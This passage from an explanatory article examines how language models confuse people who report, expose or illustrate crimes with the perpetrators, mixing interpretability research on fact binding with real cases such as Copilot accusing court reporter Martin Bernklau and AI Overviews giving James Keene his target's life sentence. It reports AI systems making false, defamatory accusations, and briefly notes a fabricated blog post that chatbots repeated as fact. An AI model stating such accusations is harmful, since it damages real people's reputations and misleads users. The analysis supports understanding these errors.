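# How language models mistake someone who discusses a topic for the subject of that topic

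## What the error is and how a language model stores and reads facts

A language model is a computer program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Language models generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries above Google's search results. People use both to look up other people, and some of the answers are false.

In an invented example, a court reporter named Mara Quill covers the trial of Tobias Renn. The court convicts Renn of fraud, and her articles about the trial go online under her name. Someone later asks a chatbot who Mara Quill is, and it answers that a court convicted her of fraud.

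Role confusion is the error of stating that a person did or is something that they only reported, exposed, studied, illustrated or suffered. Chatbots have made this error about real people, including some who had reported or exposed the crimes the chatbots attributed to them. "Role" here means the part a person plays in an event, not the system, user and assistant roles in chat software.

### A fact in three parts

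Researchers often write a fact as a triple: (entity, relation, attribute). The entity is the person or thing the statement is about, the attribute is what the statement attaches to it, and the relation is the link between them. Quill's articles support two triples, and the chatbot's answer amounts to another:

- (Renn, committed, fraud): true
- (Quill, reported on, fraud): true
- (Quill, committed, fraud): false

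"Quill committed fraud" differs from the true statement "Quill reported on fraud" only in the relation, and from the true statement "Renn committed fraud" only in the name. So the wrong answer alone does not show what went wrong inside the model. The model may have linked Quill to fraud but lost what kind of link it was, or it may have kept the fact that someone committed fraud but attached it to the wrong person.

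A co-occurrence count records how often two words appear near each other, but not how they are related. Quill's byline is on every article she wrote about the trial, so her name may appear near "fraud" as often as Renn's does.

The notation varies. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) puts the relation first, as in *lives(Alice, Paris)*. Many interpretability papers call the entity the "subject", whatever the sentence says about it. Triples also leave out detail. "Reported on fraud", for example, is shorthand for a longer story about a trial, a verdict and another man. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) treats facts as whole propositions instead, because the facts it takes from Wikipedia may involve several relations at once.

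### Errors that look the same from outside

A chatbot might accuse Mara Quill of fraud because it merged her with another Mara Quill who is a fraudster, not because it confused anyone's role. A similar error affected the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025. A First Nation near Halifax cancelled his concert because a Google AI summary described him as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac later learned that the claims came from articles about another man with the same last name, according to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*. He sued Google in Ontario and ended the suit in August 2026, as The Canadian Press reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

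Researchers can produce such mergers deliberately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and prompted models to write biographies, aiming for paragraphs in which every claim is true of someone but no one person fits them all. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) includes a similar test item that pairs a passage about Peter Cusack the field-recording musician with one about Peter Cusack the Sydney rugby league player. These items involve people who share a name, so a model could handle all of them perfectly and still accuse Quill, whose name is different from Renn's.

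The accusation might also be an invention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned a particular one can only guess. The researchers proved that if a freshly trained model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 percent of the birthdays appear exactly once, at least about 20 percent of the answers should be wrong.

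The best-known accusation of this type concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that ChatGPT told him he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. The same answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, and The Decoder said it was unclear where this mixture of true and false details came from. The case counts as an invention mainly because there is no known text that could have led to it.

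Finally, the model may have accurately copied the relation between a person and a topic from a source that was false. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a made-up article about how good he was at eating hot dogs, and chatbots repeated it, as he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that keeps a register of AI incidents, recorded in *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) that both chatbots had used the post as a source.

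Telling these errors apart requires checking the texts behind the answer. The error is role confusion only if the articles exist, are accurate, concern this Mara Quill, and attribute the fraud to someone else.

### From text to answer

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool that lets non-experts look inside language models. The software may also split an unusual surname into several tokens.

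Language models are trained largely to predict the next token. The model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might follow. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The task doesn't label who did what to whom, but a model may still have to keep track of it to predict well, because a report of Renn's sentencing continues differently from a profile of Quill. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models contain both shallow word statistics and more structured mechanisms. On that view, it is useful to ask which of the two produced a false answer.

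Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and update that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one token and one layer is called an activation. In each layer, attention heads copy information from some tokens to others, and then a feed-forward layer (a small network, also called an MLP) processes each token separately, adding to the information that has arrived there. In the standard design, only attention moves information between tokens. *Sightline* (2026) bases its method for tracing the flow of data through a model on this fact.

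Attention at each token can read only from that token and earlier ones. In the sentence "Quill reported that Renn committed fraud", the activations at "Quill" can hold nothing from this sentence about Renn or the fraud, because they come later. The model can link the fraud to a person only at "fraud" or a later token, where attention can read from "Quill" as easily as from "Renn".

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of token *i* is e^(logit of *i*) divided by the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens. The software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

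*Failure by Interference* (2025) describes how each attention head adds its own contribution to the running vector. One head can therefore raise the score of "Renn" while another raises that of "Quill". Suppose the question is who committed the fraud, and "Renn" gets a logit of 5, "Quill" gets 4, and everything else scores too low to matter. Renn's probability is then about 0.73 and Quill's 0.27. If the software samples tokens according to their probabilities, more than a quarter of the answers will name Quill, the reporter, even though Renn is the correct answer and has the higher score.

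### Reading errors and memory errors

A language model can draw on Quill's articles in two ways. The articles may be in the context, which is the text the model is given when it answers. Either a user pasted them in, or they were added through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the pages it finds to the prompt. If the articles were only in the training data, the model has to rely on its weights. Researchers call the information stored in the weights parametric memory.

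The two kinds of error also differ in where the model holds the relevant facts. Weights stay the same between conversations, while the model computes new activations for each text. Feng and Steinhardt point out that when a text links Alice to Paris and Bob to Bangkok, the model must represent those pairings in its activations, since the weights cannot contain them. Matching attributes to entities is called binding, and a reading error about Quill would be a failure of binding or of a later step that uses it. In a memory error, the model has no article to consult, so the fault lies in what training stored in the weights or in how the model retrieves it in response to the question.

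Models can make attribution errors even when they are given the source document. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), a study of chatbots answering questions about supplied documents, describes how models turned a senator's opinion at a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, leaving out the senator. Role confusion goes a step further by keeping the speaker in the answer and applying the claim to them.

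Many answers draw on both the prompt and the model's memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" and recorded whether the answer followed the text or memory. Larger models tended to answer from memory more often. Yet rewording the question alone shifted the share of memory-based answers by up to 95 percentage points, and replacing the false sentence with a fluent passage supporting it made the text's answer more probable in every model. It is therefore hard to treat a model's reliance on text or memory as a fixed trait. The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

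Tests with invented people help separate errors of recall from errors of reading. No training text describes an invented person such as Mara Quill, so a wrong answer about an article in the context must come from misreading it. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to 100 Wikipedia excerpts, replacing real names, dates and numbers with fictitious ones while keeping the structure of each text. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers changed with the swap. Their wrong answers were seldom the real-world ones, so recall was not the main cause. Unfamiliar names themselves apparently make reading harder. A test with invented reporters may therefore overstate how often models misread articles about famous ones, and it doesn't measure errors caused by false associations with a famous name.

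The remedy depends on how the error arose. If the model misread a supplied page, a developer can check the answer against that page. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call an answer faithful if it agrees with a supplied source and factual if it agrees with the world. An accusation against Quill drawn from her own accurate articles is neither faithful nor factual. An answer repeating Germain's hot-dog story was faithful to his article but false, so checking it against the article would not have caught the error.

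When a model makes an error from memory, there is no page to check it against until someone supplies one. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, notes in its entry on the Holmen case that ChatGPT now searches current news articles when it looks for information. That could well help Holmen, since the news doesn't report any crime by him. For Quill, the same search would bring up the articles she wrote about fraud, and a model that misreads bylines could mistake her for their subject.

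Some memory errors occur because the model never stored a fact, and others because it stored the fact but can't recall it when asked. Calderon and colleagues separated the two by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The strongest models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 percent, but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent unless they could write out intermediate reasoning first. More training data helps with missing facts, while recalling stored ones requires changes in how the model uses what it has. If a model has stored (Quill, works as, court reporter) but fails to recall it, a stronger association between her name and fraud might determine its answer instead. This is conjecture, and Wikipedia facts are probably stored better than a local reporter's career. The weights may also hold the false triple itself, in which case better recall would only make the model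 produce it more reliably.

### Correlation and intervention

Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which of these happened, and the correlations they find there can be misleading. For example, they can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information from a model's activations. Even if a probe can detect from the activations at Quill's name that she has something to do with fraud, the model may not use that information when it answers.

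A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher changes the activation and checks whether the answer changes. In patching, the replacement activation comes from a run on a different text. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a model completes with "Rome". They ran the model on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, took the layer 20 activation at "Tower", and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The model then completed the prompt with "Paris". They also read the same activation directly, by converting it into vocabulary scores as if it came from the last layer. This gave a fair idea of its contents, but "France" ranked first and "Paris" only third.

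Beckmann and Queloz describe a more drastic intervention on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers had found a pattern of activity that appeared whenever a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, which showed only a correlation. When they then forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The topic had become a description of the speaker, which is at least reminiscent of Quill's case, though such a strong intervention is a poor guide to ordinary conversations.

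A closer test would use two sentences that differ only in the verb, "Quill reported the fraud" and "Quill committed the fraud". A researcher could run the model on both, copy activations from the second run into the first, one token and layer at a time, and ask the model after each swap what Quill did. If the model now answers that Quill committed the fraud, the copied activation carried enough information about Quill's relation to the fraud to change the answer. If the answer stays the same, that information is elsewhere or in several places at once.

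Experiments like this need access to a model's activations, which outsiders have for open models but not for ChatGPT or Google's summaries. No one has published an internal analysis of a model that accused a real reporter. An experiment can show that some model contains a mechanism that could produce the error, but the claim that the same mechanism caused any particular case remains a hypothesis.

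## People accused by chatbots of crimes they reported, exposed or illustrated

Even without access to the model, outsiders can often find out what a falsely accused person did, what the user typed, how the chatbot replied and whether it searched the web first. These details help them judge whether the model misread a web page or answered from its training data.

### The designer and the missing name

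Cheryl Grimmer was three years old when she disappeared from a beach in Wollongong, Australia, in 1970. News reports called the suspect by the pseudonym "Mercury" because he was a minor at the time. In October 2025 a politician named him in the New South Wales parliament, where legal privilege protects members from lawsuits over what they say. The Sydney Morning Herald ran an illustration with its story and credited the designer, as newspapers usually do.

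Google's AI Mode named the designer as the child's murderer in response to the query "Cheryl Grimmer Mercury name". AI Mode is a version of Google's search that retrieves web pages and writes a conversational answer from them. The Herald withheld the designer's name when it reported the error. Google quickly corrected the answer, according to UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney.

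The query asked for a name, which may have made this error more likely. If the retrieved article discussed Mercury without naming him, the illustrator's name would have been one of the few in it with no other part in the story. The credit line "Illustration: Mara Quill" also has no verb, so readers rely on their knowledge of newspaper layout to understand that Quill drew the picture. Converting the page to plain text may remove that layout and leave the name next to a sentence about a killing. This explanation is a guess, because nobody outside Google knows what text the model received.

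The Herald also reported a milder case, in which one of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, mistook two reporters for the buyers of a house they had written about. The story involved no crime, so a general tendency to link journalists with crime can't explain the error.

### James Keene and the man he informed on

James Keene's case is harder to classify because he has a criminal past. In 1997 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to distribute drugs and received a ten-year prison sentence. He then agreed to work as an FBI informant in prison, gathering evidence against the suspected serial killer Larry Hall in exchange for a pardon. A court eventually convicted Hall, and Keene had his own conviction expunged. His memoir about the episode became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*. This account comes from a federal court ruling that the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes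 at length in *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (Reason, 2026).

Keene alleges that at least four AI Overviews made false statements about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. Three of them answered the search "Jimmy Keene net worth":

- The first stated that he was serving life without parole for multiple convictions.
- The second stated that the life sentence was for murdering three women.
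- The third stated that a court had convicted him of drug trafficking.

The fourth answered "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" by stating that he was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. Bot Mutiny, a website that covers AI lawsuits, reports in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) that he also alleges Google answered a question about his net worth by stating that the name "refers to a criminal, not a celebrity".

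The life sentence and the prison match Hall, who received life without parole for kidnapping a teenage girl and went to a federal prison in Butner. The three murders don't match either man's convictions, so confusing the two men can't explain everything in the alleged answers.

According to Keene's complaint, each Overview cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. But a page about Keene would almost certainly mention Hall, and the model may have attached a sentence about Hall's punishment to Keene. In the invented passage "Keene befriended Hall in prison. He is serving a life sentence," the word "he" could refer to either man. A reader who knows that Keene went free will choose Hall, but a model that doesn't use that information could choose Keene, particularly when the question is about Keene. Keene's real drug conviction might also make the wrong reading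 seem more plausible.

Judge Thomas Durkin of the Northern District of Illinois let part of the suit proceed on 14 September 2026. He allowed the claims over the three Overviews that mentioned a life sentence, but not the claim over drug trafficking, which is the closest to Keene's guilty plea. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Durkin decided only that Keene's allegations could support a defamation claim. Keene still has to prove them.

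Google had argued that every AI Overview carries a disclaimer that it may include mistakes. Keene replied that his lawyer had seen no disclaimer in test searches, and Durkin left that dispute for later. Google also argued that users could check the linked Wikipedia article. Durkin answered that someone searching for a person's net worth has little reason to suspect the summary, and that a citation makes the summary look like a report of checkable facts. So a link to an accurate source may not protect the person and may make the false statement more believable.

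Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that the case treats him as a limited public figure, so he must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were true. He alleges that he complained to Google on 27 May 2025, on 31 May and again after 27 June, and that the company privately apologised. According to the amended complaint, an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence in Butner on 15 June 2026.

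The other new allegations concern Keene's own record. In July 2026 an Overview allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in September another called him a former "kingpin". A third allegedly stated that he received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. The ten-year sentence is real, but Keene denies that he ever sold guns, faced weapons charges or was a kingpin. If he is right, these answers exaggerated his record, and only the Butner answers, which gave him Hall's record, would be role confusion.

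The amount sought in the complaint is at least $2.5 million in one place and appears to be $250 million in another. Google had not responded to the complaint when Bot Mutiny published its report on 15 October.

### Martin Bernklau and the defendants without names

Martin Bernklau covered trials in Tübingen, Germany, for decades and wrote a culture blog. In 2024 he typed his name and "Tübingen" into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see what it would say about his articles. Copilot answered that a 54-year-old man of that name had faced charges of abusing children and wards, had confessed in court and was remorseful. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the chatbot also gave his full address and phone number and, on request, directions to his home.

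In a German television report, published in English by the video-translation company alugha, Bernklau recalls that Copilot also described him as a 37-year-old drug addict who had escaped and taken a hostage. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* recounts another answer that described him as a dishonest undertaker who exploited grieving women. According to heise online, all of these people were defendants in cases he had reported on.

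Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, argues in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) that Bernklau's articles were presumably in the training data, so the words most strongly associated with his name were about the crimes he covered. This would explain why Copilot's answers were about crime, but it doesn't explain as well why they gave him two different ages, 54 and 37. A general association between "Bernklau" and "abuse" also wouldn't supply an age, a confession and a show of remorse. The answers look more like descriptions of separate defendants, each copied with its details and given Bernklau's name.

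German newspapers usually withhold a defendant's full name and write something like "the 54-year-old". The reporter's byline may then be the only full name on the page. If so, Copilot's error resembles the one about the designer, because in both cases the text described an offender without naming him and the model used the name of someone who had worked on the article.

The model could have read those articles when it answered or learned them in training. The founder of alugha, a guest on the television programme, explained that Copilot combines Bing search results with ChatGPT. This makes a reading error the more likely explanation, since a model is more likely to reproduce a local defendant's age from a page in its context than from one of many millions of training texts. But he was describing the product in general, and Microsoft has not disclosed which pages, if any, Copilot retrieved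 for the answers Bernklau received.

The Decoder's reporter asked Copilot about Bernklau after the German broadcaster SWR had covered the case, and it correctly answered that an AI system had falsely labelled him a criminal. The answer relied on SWR's report, so Copilot was apparently using recent web pages by then. However, its citations included videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem, and only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's. The links under a Copilot answer are therefore poor evidence of which pages the model used.

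Bernklau also asked Copilot whether he was really a convicted father. It confirmed that he was a father and called it unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. Earlier answers in a chat normally remain in the context, so the model could have based this reply on its own false accusation rather than on any independent evidence.

*AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026), a video report for the German broadcaster DW, says Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed. Prosecutors in Tübingen rejected his criminal complaint because no real person had written the statements. The accusations disappeared after a data protection official contacted Microsoft, but they returned three days later. His lawyer then sent Microsoft a cease-and-desist demand, according to The Register's *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024).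 Thorne reports that Microsoft later gave Copilot a fixed reply clearing Bernklau.

### Brian Hood and Marietje Schaake

ChatGPT most likely had no web pages to draw on when it accused Brian Hood, unlike both Google products and probably Copilot. Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, Australia, had earlier worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He told the authorities about bribes that people connected with the company and its sister firm Securency had paid foreign officials to win banknote-printing contracts. Prosecutors never charged him.

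In early 2023, ChatGPT answered a question about Hood's role in the Securency bribery affair with the claim that he had been involved in paying officials in Indonesia and Malaysia and had gone to jail. Hood had actually exposed the bribery. Most users at the time had a version of ChatGPT that couldn't search the web, so the model probably produced the answer from its weights.

The model may have stored a link between Hood and the scandal without storing that he was the whistleblower, and then supplied the most common ending to a bribery story, a prison sentence. Alternatively, it may have stored a fact about one of the accused men and attached it to Hood. The wording of the question may also have contributed, since asking what "role" someone had in a bribery affair suggests involvement, although it is a reasonable question to ask about a whistleblower.

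Hood's lawyers wrote to OpenAI in March 2023, giving it 28 days to correct the errors, and prepared what would have been one of the first defamation suits over a chatbot. Reports differ on whether the two sides settled or Hood dropped the matter because suing would have cost too much. No court ruled on whether OpenAI had defamed him.

The case of Marietje Schaake is older and less clear. Schaake is a Dutch former member of the European Parliament who later worked on technology policy at Stanford University. In August 2022, a Stanford colleague trying out BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot from Meta, asked it who is a terrorist. It answered that this depended on who was asked, but that some governments and two international organisations regarded Schaake as one. It then described her political career accurately.

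The user's question contained the accusation but did not mention Schaake, whose name came from the model. In the cases of Keene, Bernklau and Hood, the user gave a name and the model supplied the accusation. BlenderBot 3 could search the internet when its software determined that a search would help, but there is no public record of whether it did so for this question.

Meta said the model had combined two unrelated pieces of information into an incorrect sentence. The other companies have explained less, but Meta didn't say what the two pieces were. Politicians who work on foreign policy and security often appear in texts that also mention terrorism. If one of those texts led to the answer, the error was role confusion; otherwise, the model added an invented claim to facts about Schaake's real career. Schaake didn't sue, later versions of the chatbot seemed to have stopped making the claim,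 and Meta closed the project in 2023.

### Namesakes, strangers and an invented lawsuit

Several other well-known accusations confused a person with someone of a similar name whose story they had no part in, so they are not examples of role confusion. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because Google reportedly merged him with a sex offender who had the same last name. Jeffrey Battle sued Microsoft over Bing in a Maryland federal court in July 2023. According to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland*, he alleges that Bing's AI summaries attributed to him the seditious conspiracy conviction of a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle.

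A 2026 ruling from Munich concerns a mix-up between companies with different names. Google's autocomplete suggested adding "scam" to searches for Verlagshaus24, a publishing house, and its subsidiary GeraMond. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that users who accepted the suggestion got an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious business practices. It also listed subscription traps, poor customer service and content that stayed locked after customers paid.

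The publishers had done none of this. According to UTS, one of the sources the Overview cited was a law firm's warning notice about another company. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes a summary of the ruling, according to which the AI had mixed the publishers up with genuinely suspect companies and drawn connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The model misread its sources, but this wasn't role confusion, because the publishers hadn't reported, exposed or studied the suspect companies. The query may again have contributed, since it already paired the publishers' names with an accusation.

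The Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction barring Google from spreading the claims. Google argued that it was only passing on third-party content, and German law generally protects search engines from direct liability for it until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court disagreed, reasoning that an AI Overview evaluates its sources and makes a new statement in its own words. According to the magazine Security Management, the court also denied AI statements the free speech protection that a person's opinions may have. Google plans to appeal. The Munich court has gone further than Durkin, who has only let Keene's case continue, but neither decision is final.

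In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit between the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and Washington State's attorney general. ChatGPT instead described an invented lawsuit in which the foundation accused Mark Walters, who hosts an American radio show about gun rights, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters had never worked for the foundation and had nothing to do with the real case.

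Thorne suggests that texts about gun rights had linked Walters's name with the foundation's. That could explain why the model named Walters rather than a stranger. It can't explain the accusation of embezzlement, because the real lawsuit wasn't about embezzlement and had no embezzler for the model to confuse with Walters.

Thorne's article also wrongly states that Walters sued successfully. When it appeared in September 2024, a Georgia judge had only refused to dismiss the suit, as Brown and Hummel (2024) reported that January in *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit*. OpenAI won summary judgment in May 2025.

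The court based its decision partly on who had read the answer. The journalist knew that ChatGPT had given him fictitious answers before, had seen several warnings about inaccurate output, and had received replies that ChatGPT couldn't provide what he wanted. The court concluded that a reasonable reader in his position couldn't have taken the output as fact. Google relied on this decision in the Keene case, but Durkin rejected the comparison because an ordinary Google search is different from asking a chatbot to produce a document.

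### How common the error is

These incidents don't show how often chatbots accuse the wrong person. Volokh counts libel suits over AI output in the United States, and a post listed in Reason's *Large Libel Models* describes two of them as the eighth and ninth. But his count includes errors of every kind, and it leaves out the designer, Bernklau, Hood and Schaake because none of them sued in an American court.

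Publicity is also a poor measure of how often this happens. Bernklau found the accusations only because he looked himself up, and as a journalist he knew how to publicize them. Someone with no reason to ask a chatbot about themselves may never learn what it tells others. False claims that do no obvious harm, such as the one about the house buyers, are even less likely to reach a newspaper or a court. heise online warns that lawyers and judges could face the same problem as reporters, since their names also appear alongside other people's crimes, but it gives no figures.

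Researchers could measure how often chatbots falsely accuse court reporters by repeatedly asking several chatbots about each reporter in a large sample and checking every accusation against the reporter's articles. The questions need repeating because chatbots' answers often vary at random, and because search results and models change. A similar sample of journalists who cover sport or gardening would show how much the topic of crime adds to the ordinary rate of false statements.

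### Reading or memory

The incidents can be sorted by the most likely source of the false statement. The last column is a judgement based on public evidence, and for Keene and Battle it depends on allegations that no court has tested.

| Person or company | True role | Did the software use web pages? | Most likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herald designer | Illustrated an article about the murder case | Yes | Reading error: role confusion |
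| James Keene | Helped the FBI investigate Hall | Yes, Wikipedia according to the citations | Reading error: role confusion, for the life sentence |
| Martin Bernklau | Reported on the trials | Probably, through Bing | Reading error more likely than memory error: role confusion |
| Brian Hood | Exposed the bribery | Probably not | Memory error: role confusion |
| Marietje Schaake | Politician and policy researcher | Unknown | Unclear: role confusion or invention |
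| Ashley MacIsaac | None | Yes | Merged with a namesake |
| Jeffrey Battle | None | Yes, through Bing | Merged with a namesake |
| Munich publishers | None | Yes | Reading error: confused with other companies |
| Mark Walters | None | Probably not | Invention |

Even the entries marked "yes" are uncertain, because a model with a page in its context may still draw on its training data. A book and a television series told Keene's story, so the model behind the AI Overviews was probably trained on plenty of text about both him and Hall. Bernklau's articles may have been in Copilot's training data as well as in Bing's search results.

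Someone with access to the systems could start by recovering the exact text the model received. For Keene, they could run the search again with the Wikipedia page removed, and then with Hall's name replaced by an invented one. If the life sentence no longer appeared in the answer once the page was removed, the error would depend on the page. If the answer still placed Keene at Butner without any page about him or Hall, the association would have to come from the model's weights. Finding out how the model made the connection would also require causal interventions.

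The tests would have to use the same model, search results and hidden instructions as the original answer, and companies replace all of these regularly. If Microsoft no longer has the version of Copilot that answered Bernklau in 2024, even its engineers may be unable to find out why Copilot accused him.

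## Experiments on how models match people to descriptions within a text

Since 2023 several research groups have used open models to study how binding works. Most of their test texts are lists of invented facts, such as who lives in which country or which box holds the coffee, so the models can't answer from memory.

### Binding IDs

This line of work began with Feng and Steinhardt. In their main test, a text stated that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and a question followed about which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model keeps the two pairs apart with tags, which they named binding IDs:

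1. At "Alice", the model adds a tag to the activation that marks it as part of the first pair. At "France", it adds a matching tag.
2. At "Bob" and "Thailand", it adds the tags of the second pair.
3. When the question mentions Bob, the model searches for the country whose tag matches Bob's.
4. It finds Thailand and answers "Bangkok".

An activation is then roughly the sum of a content vector and a tag vector. For pair number *k*:

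- activation at the name = f_E(name) + b_E(*k*)
- activation at the attribute = f_A(attribute) + b_A(*k*)

The *f* terms represent the word itself, and the *b* terms represent only which pair it belongs to. In the text "Quill is the reporter. Renn is the fraudster," the names carry the tags b_E(0) and b_E(1), and the descriptions carry b_A(0) and b_A(1). If the tags on the two names changed places, the model would answer that Quill is the fraudster, even though it had represented all four words correctly.

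Feng and Steinhardt made this swap in a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They could not measure a tag directly, so they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging activations over 500 texts. They added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's. With a correction for the model's general preference for some answers, accuracy was 99 to 100 percent before the swap and at most 3 percent after it. The model now answered with Bob's city when asked about Alice, and vice versa. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries restored the original pairs and returned accuracy to at least 97 percent. Using random vectors of the same length instead had almost no effect.

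Two further tests checked what the model uses to match the pairs. The first tested factorizability, the prediction that the activation at a word holds everything the model uses about that member of the pair. The researchers replaced the activation at "France" with one from the same place in a text about another country. The model then answered with the other country's capital for Alice, and its answer for Bob stayed the same. When they replaced the name as well, the model matched the new name to the new country and gave all the options roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice.

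The other prediction, position independence, was that the model would match tags wherever the words appear. Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information that attention uses so that the two names appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. Moving a country closer to the question slightly raised its probability, whichever person the question was about. This bias towards recent words operates alongside the tags. On a news page, it would slightly favour the last crime mentioned, regardless of who committed it.

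A model can also mismatch names and descriptions when their tags are too similar. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the two pairs' tags in a 13-billion-parameter model, then added new tags at varying distances. When the tags were far apart, the model answered accurately. When they were close, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance for two options. So a model can register both names and both descriptions and still match them no better than chance. The researchers created this confusion artificially, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary text causes it.

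Tags taken from one kind of text also worked in others. Feng and Steinhardt took tags from other tasks and inserted them into lists of three people and three countries, where chance is 33 percent. Tags from texts that list all the names before all the countries gave 87 percent accuracy, almost the same as the original task's tags. Tags from sentences about coloured shapes gave 71 percent. The mechanism also worked in short texts where two people shared a name. The model could tell a Carol from Italy apart from a Carol from Japan, and swapping tags made it swap their hobbies.

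The results were weaker for a task more like journalism, in which the model had to infer each person's occupation from a biography about a sentence long. Replacing the activation at the name still changed the answer as predicted, but replacing the activation at the first word of the biography did not, because the information was spread over many words. Tags from this task gave only 47 percent accuracy when transferred to the countries task. An account of a crime also takes many words, so no single activation is likely to hold all of it. In a multiple-choice task, a different model stored each letter and its option together at the option's tokens, without using abstract tags.

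### Order in the text

According to Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, binding IDs largely encode order. They used texts that list the contents of seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and looked for the directions along which a model's activations varied most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the boxes were arranged along one of these directions in the order they appeared in the text.

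Changing an activation along this direction changed the binding. When Dai and colleagues moved the activation for Box Z one step, the model answered that the box contained the stone. After two steps it named the map, and more steps produced items further down the list. Some steps repeated or skipped an item because each place in the order covers a range of values. Models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Pythia families also encoded order this way.

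Order here means a pair's position in the list, not a token's position in the text. Adding filler phrases before the list shifted every token in it, but the values along the direction barely correlated with the size of the shift. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a similar system for short stories, in which characters, objects and the objects' states each receive an ordering ID, and the model finds a state by looking back for the one that carries the IDs of the right character and object.

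In a test especially relevant to role confusion, Dai and colleagues rewrote the lists so that items and boxes appeared in the same order but without any stated relation. For example, the bell and Box F were just "scattered around". The order values of the items and boxes still correlated strongly, only slightly less than when the text put the items in the boxes. The order signal therefore carries little information about whether the text relates two things.

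Matching names to descriptions by their order could lead a model to make a false accusation. Suppose a newspaper page begins with "By Mara Quill" and then describes the crimes of an unnamed man. Quill's is the first name and the fraud is the first crime, so the model could give them the same place in the order although no sentence connects them. But Dai and colleagues measured only the correlation and did not test whether a model would answer that the bell was in Box F.

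### Three mechanisms

Order works well in a list of two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 and found that models combine it with two other methods. In their main example, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. A model can answer "What does Tim love?" in three ways:

- **Positional:** it works out that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the drink from the fourth group.
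- **Lexical:** it uses the word "Tim" and retrieves whatever is bound to it.
- **Reflexive:** it follows a pointer that leads directly to "tea". This pointer comes originally from the answer word itself.

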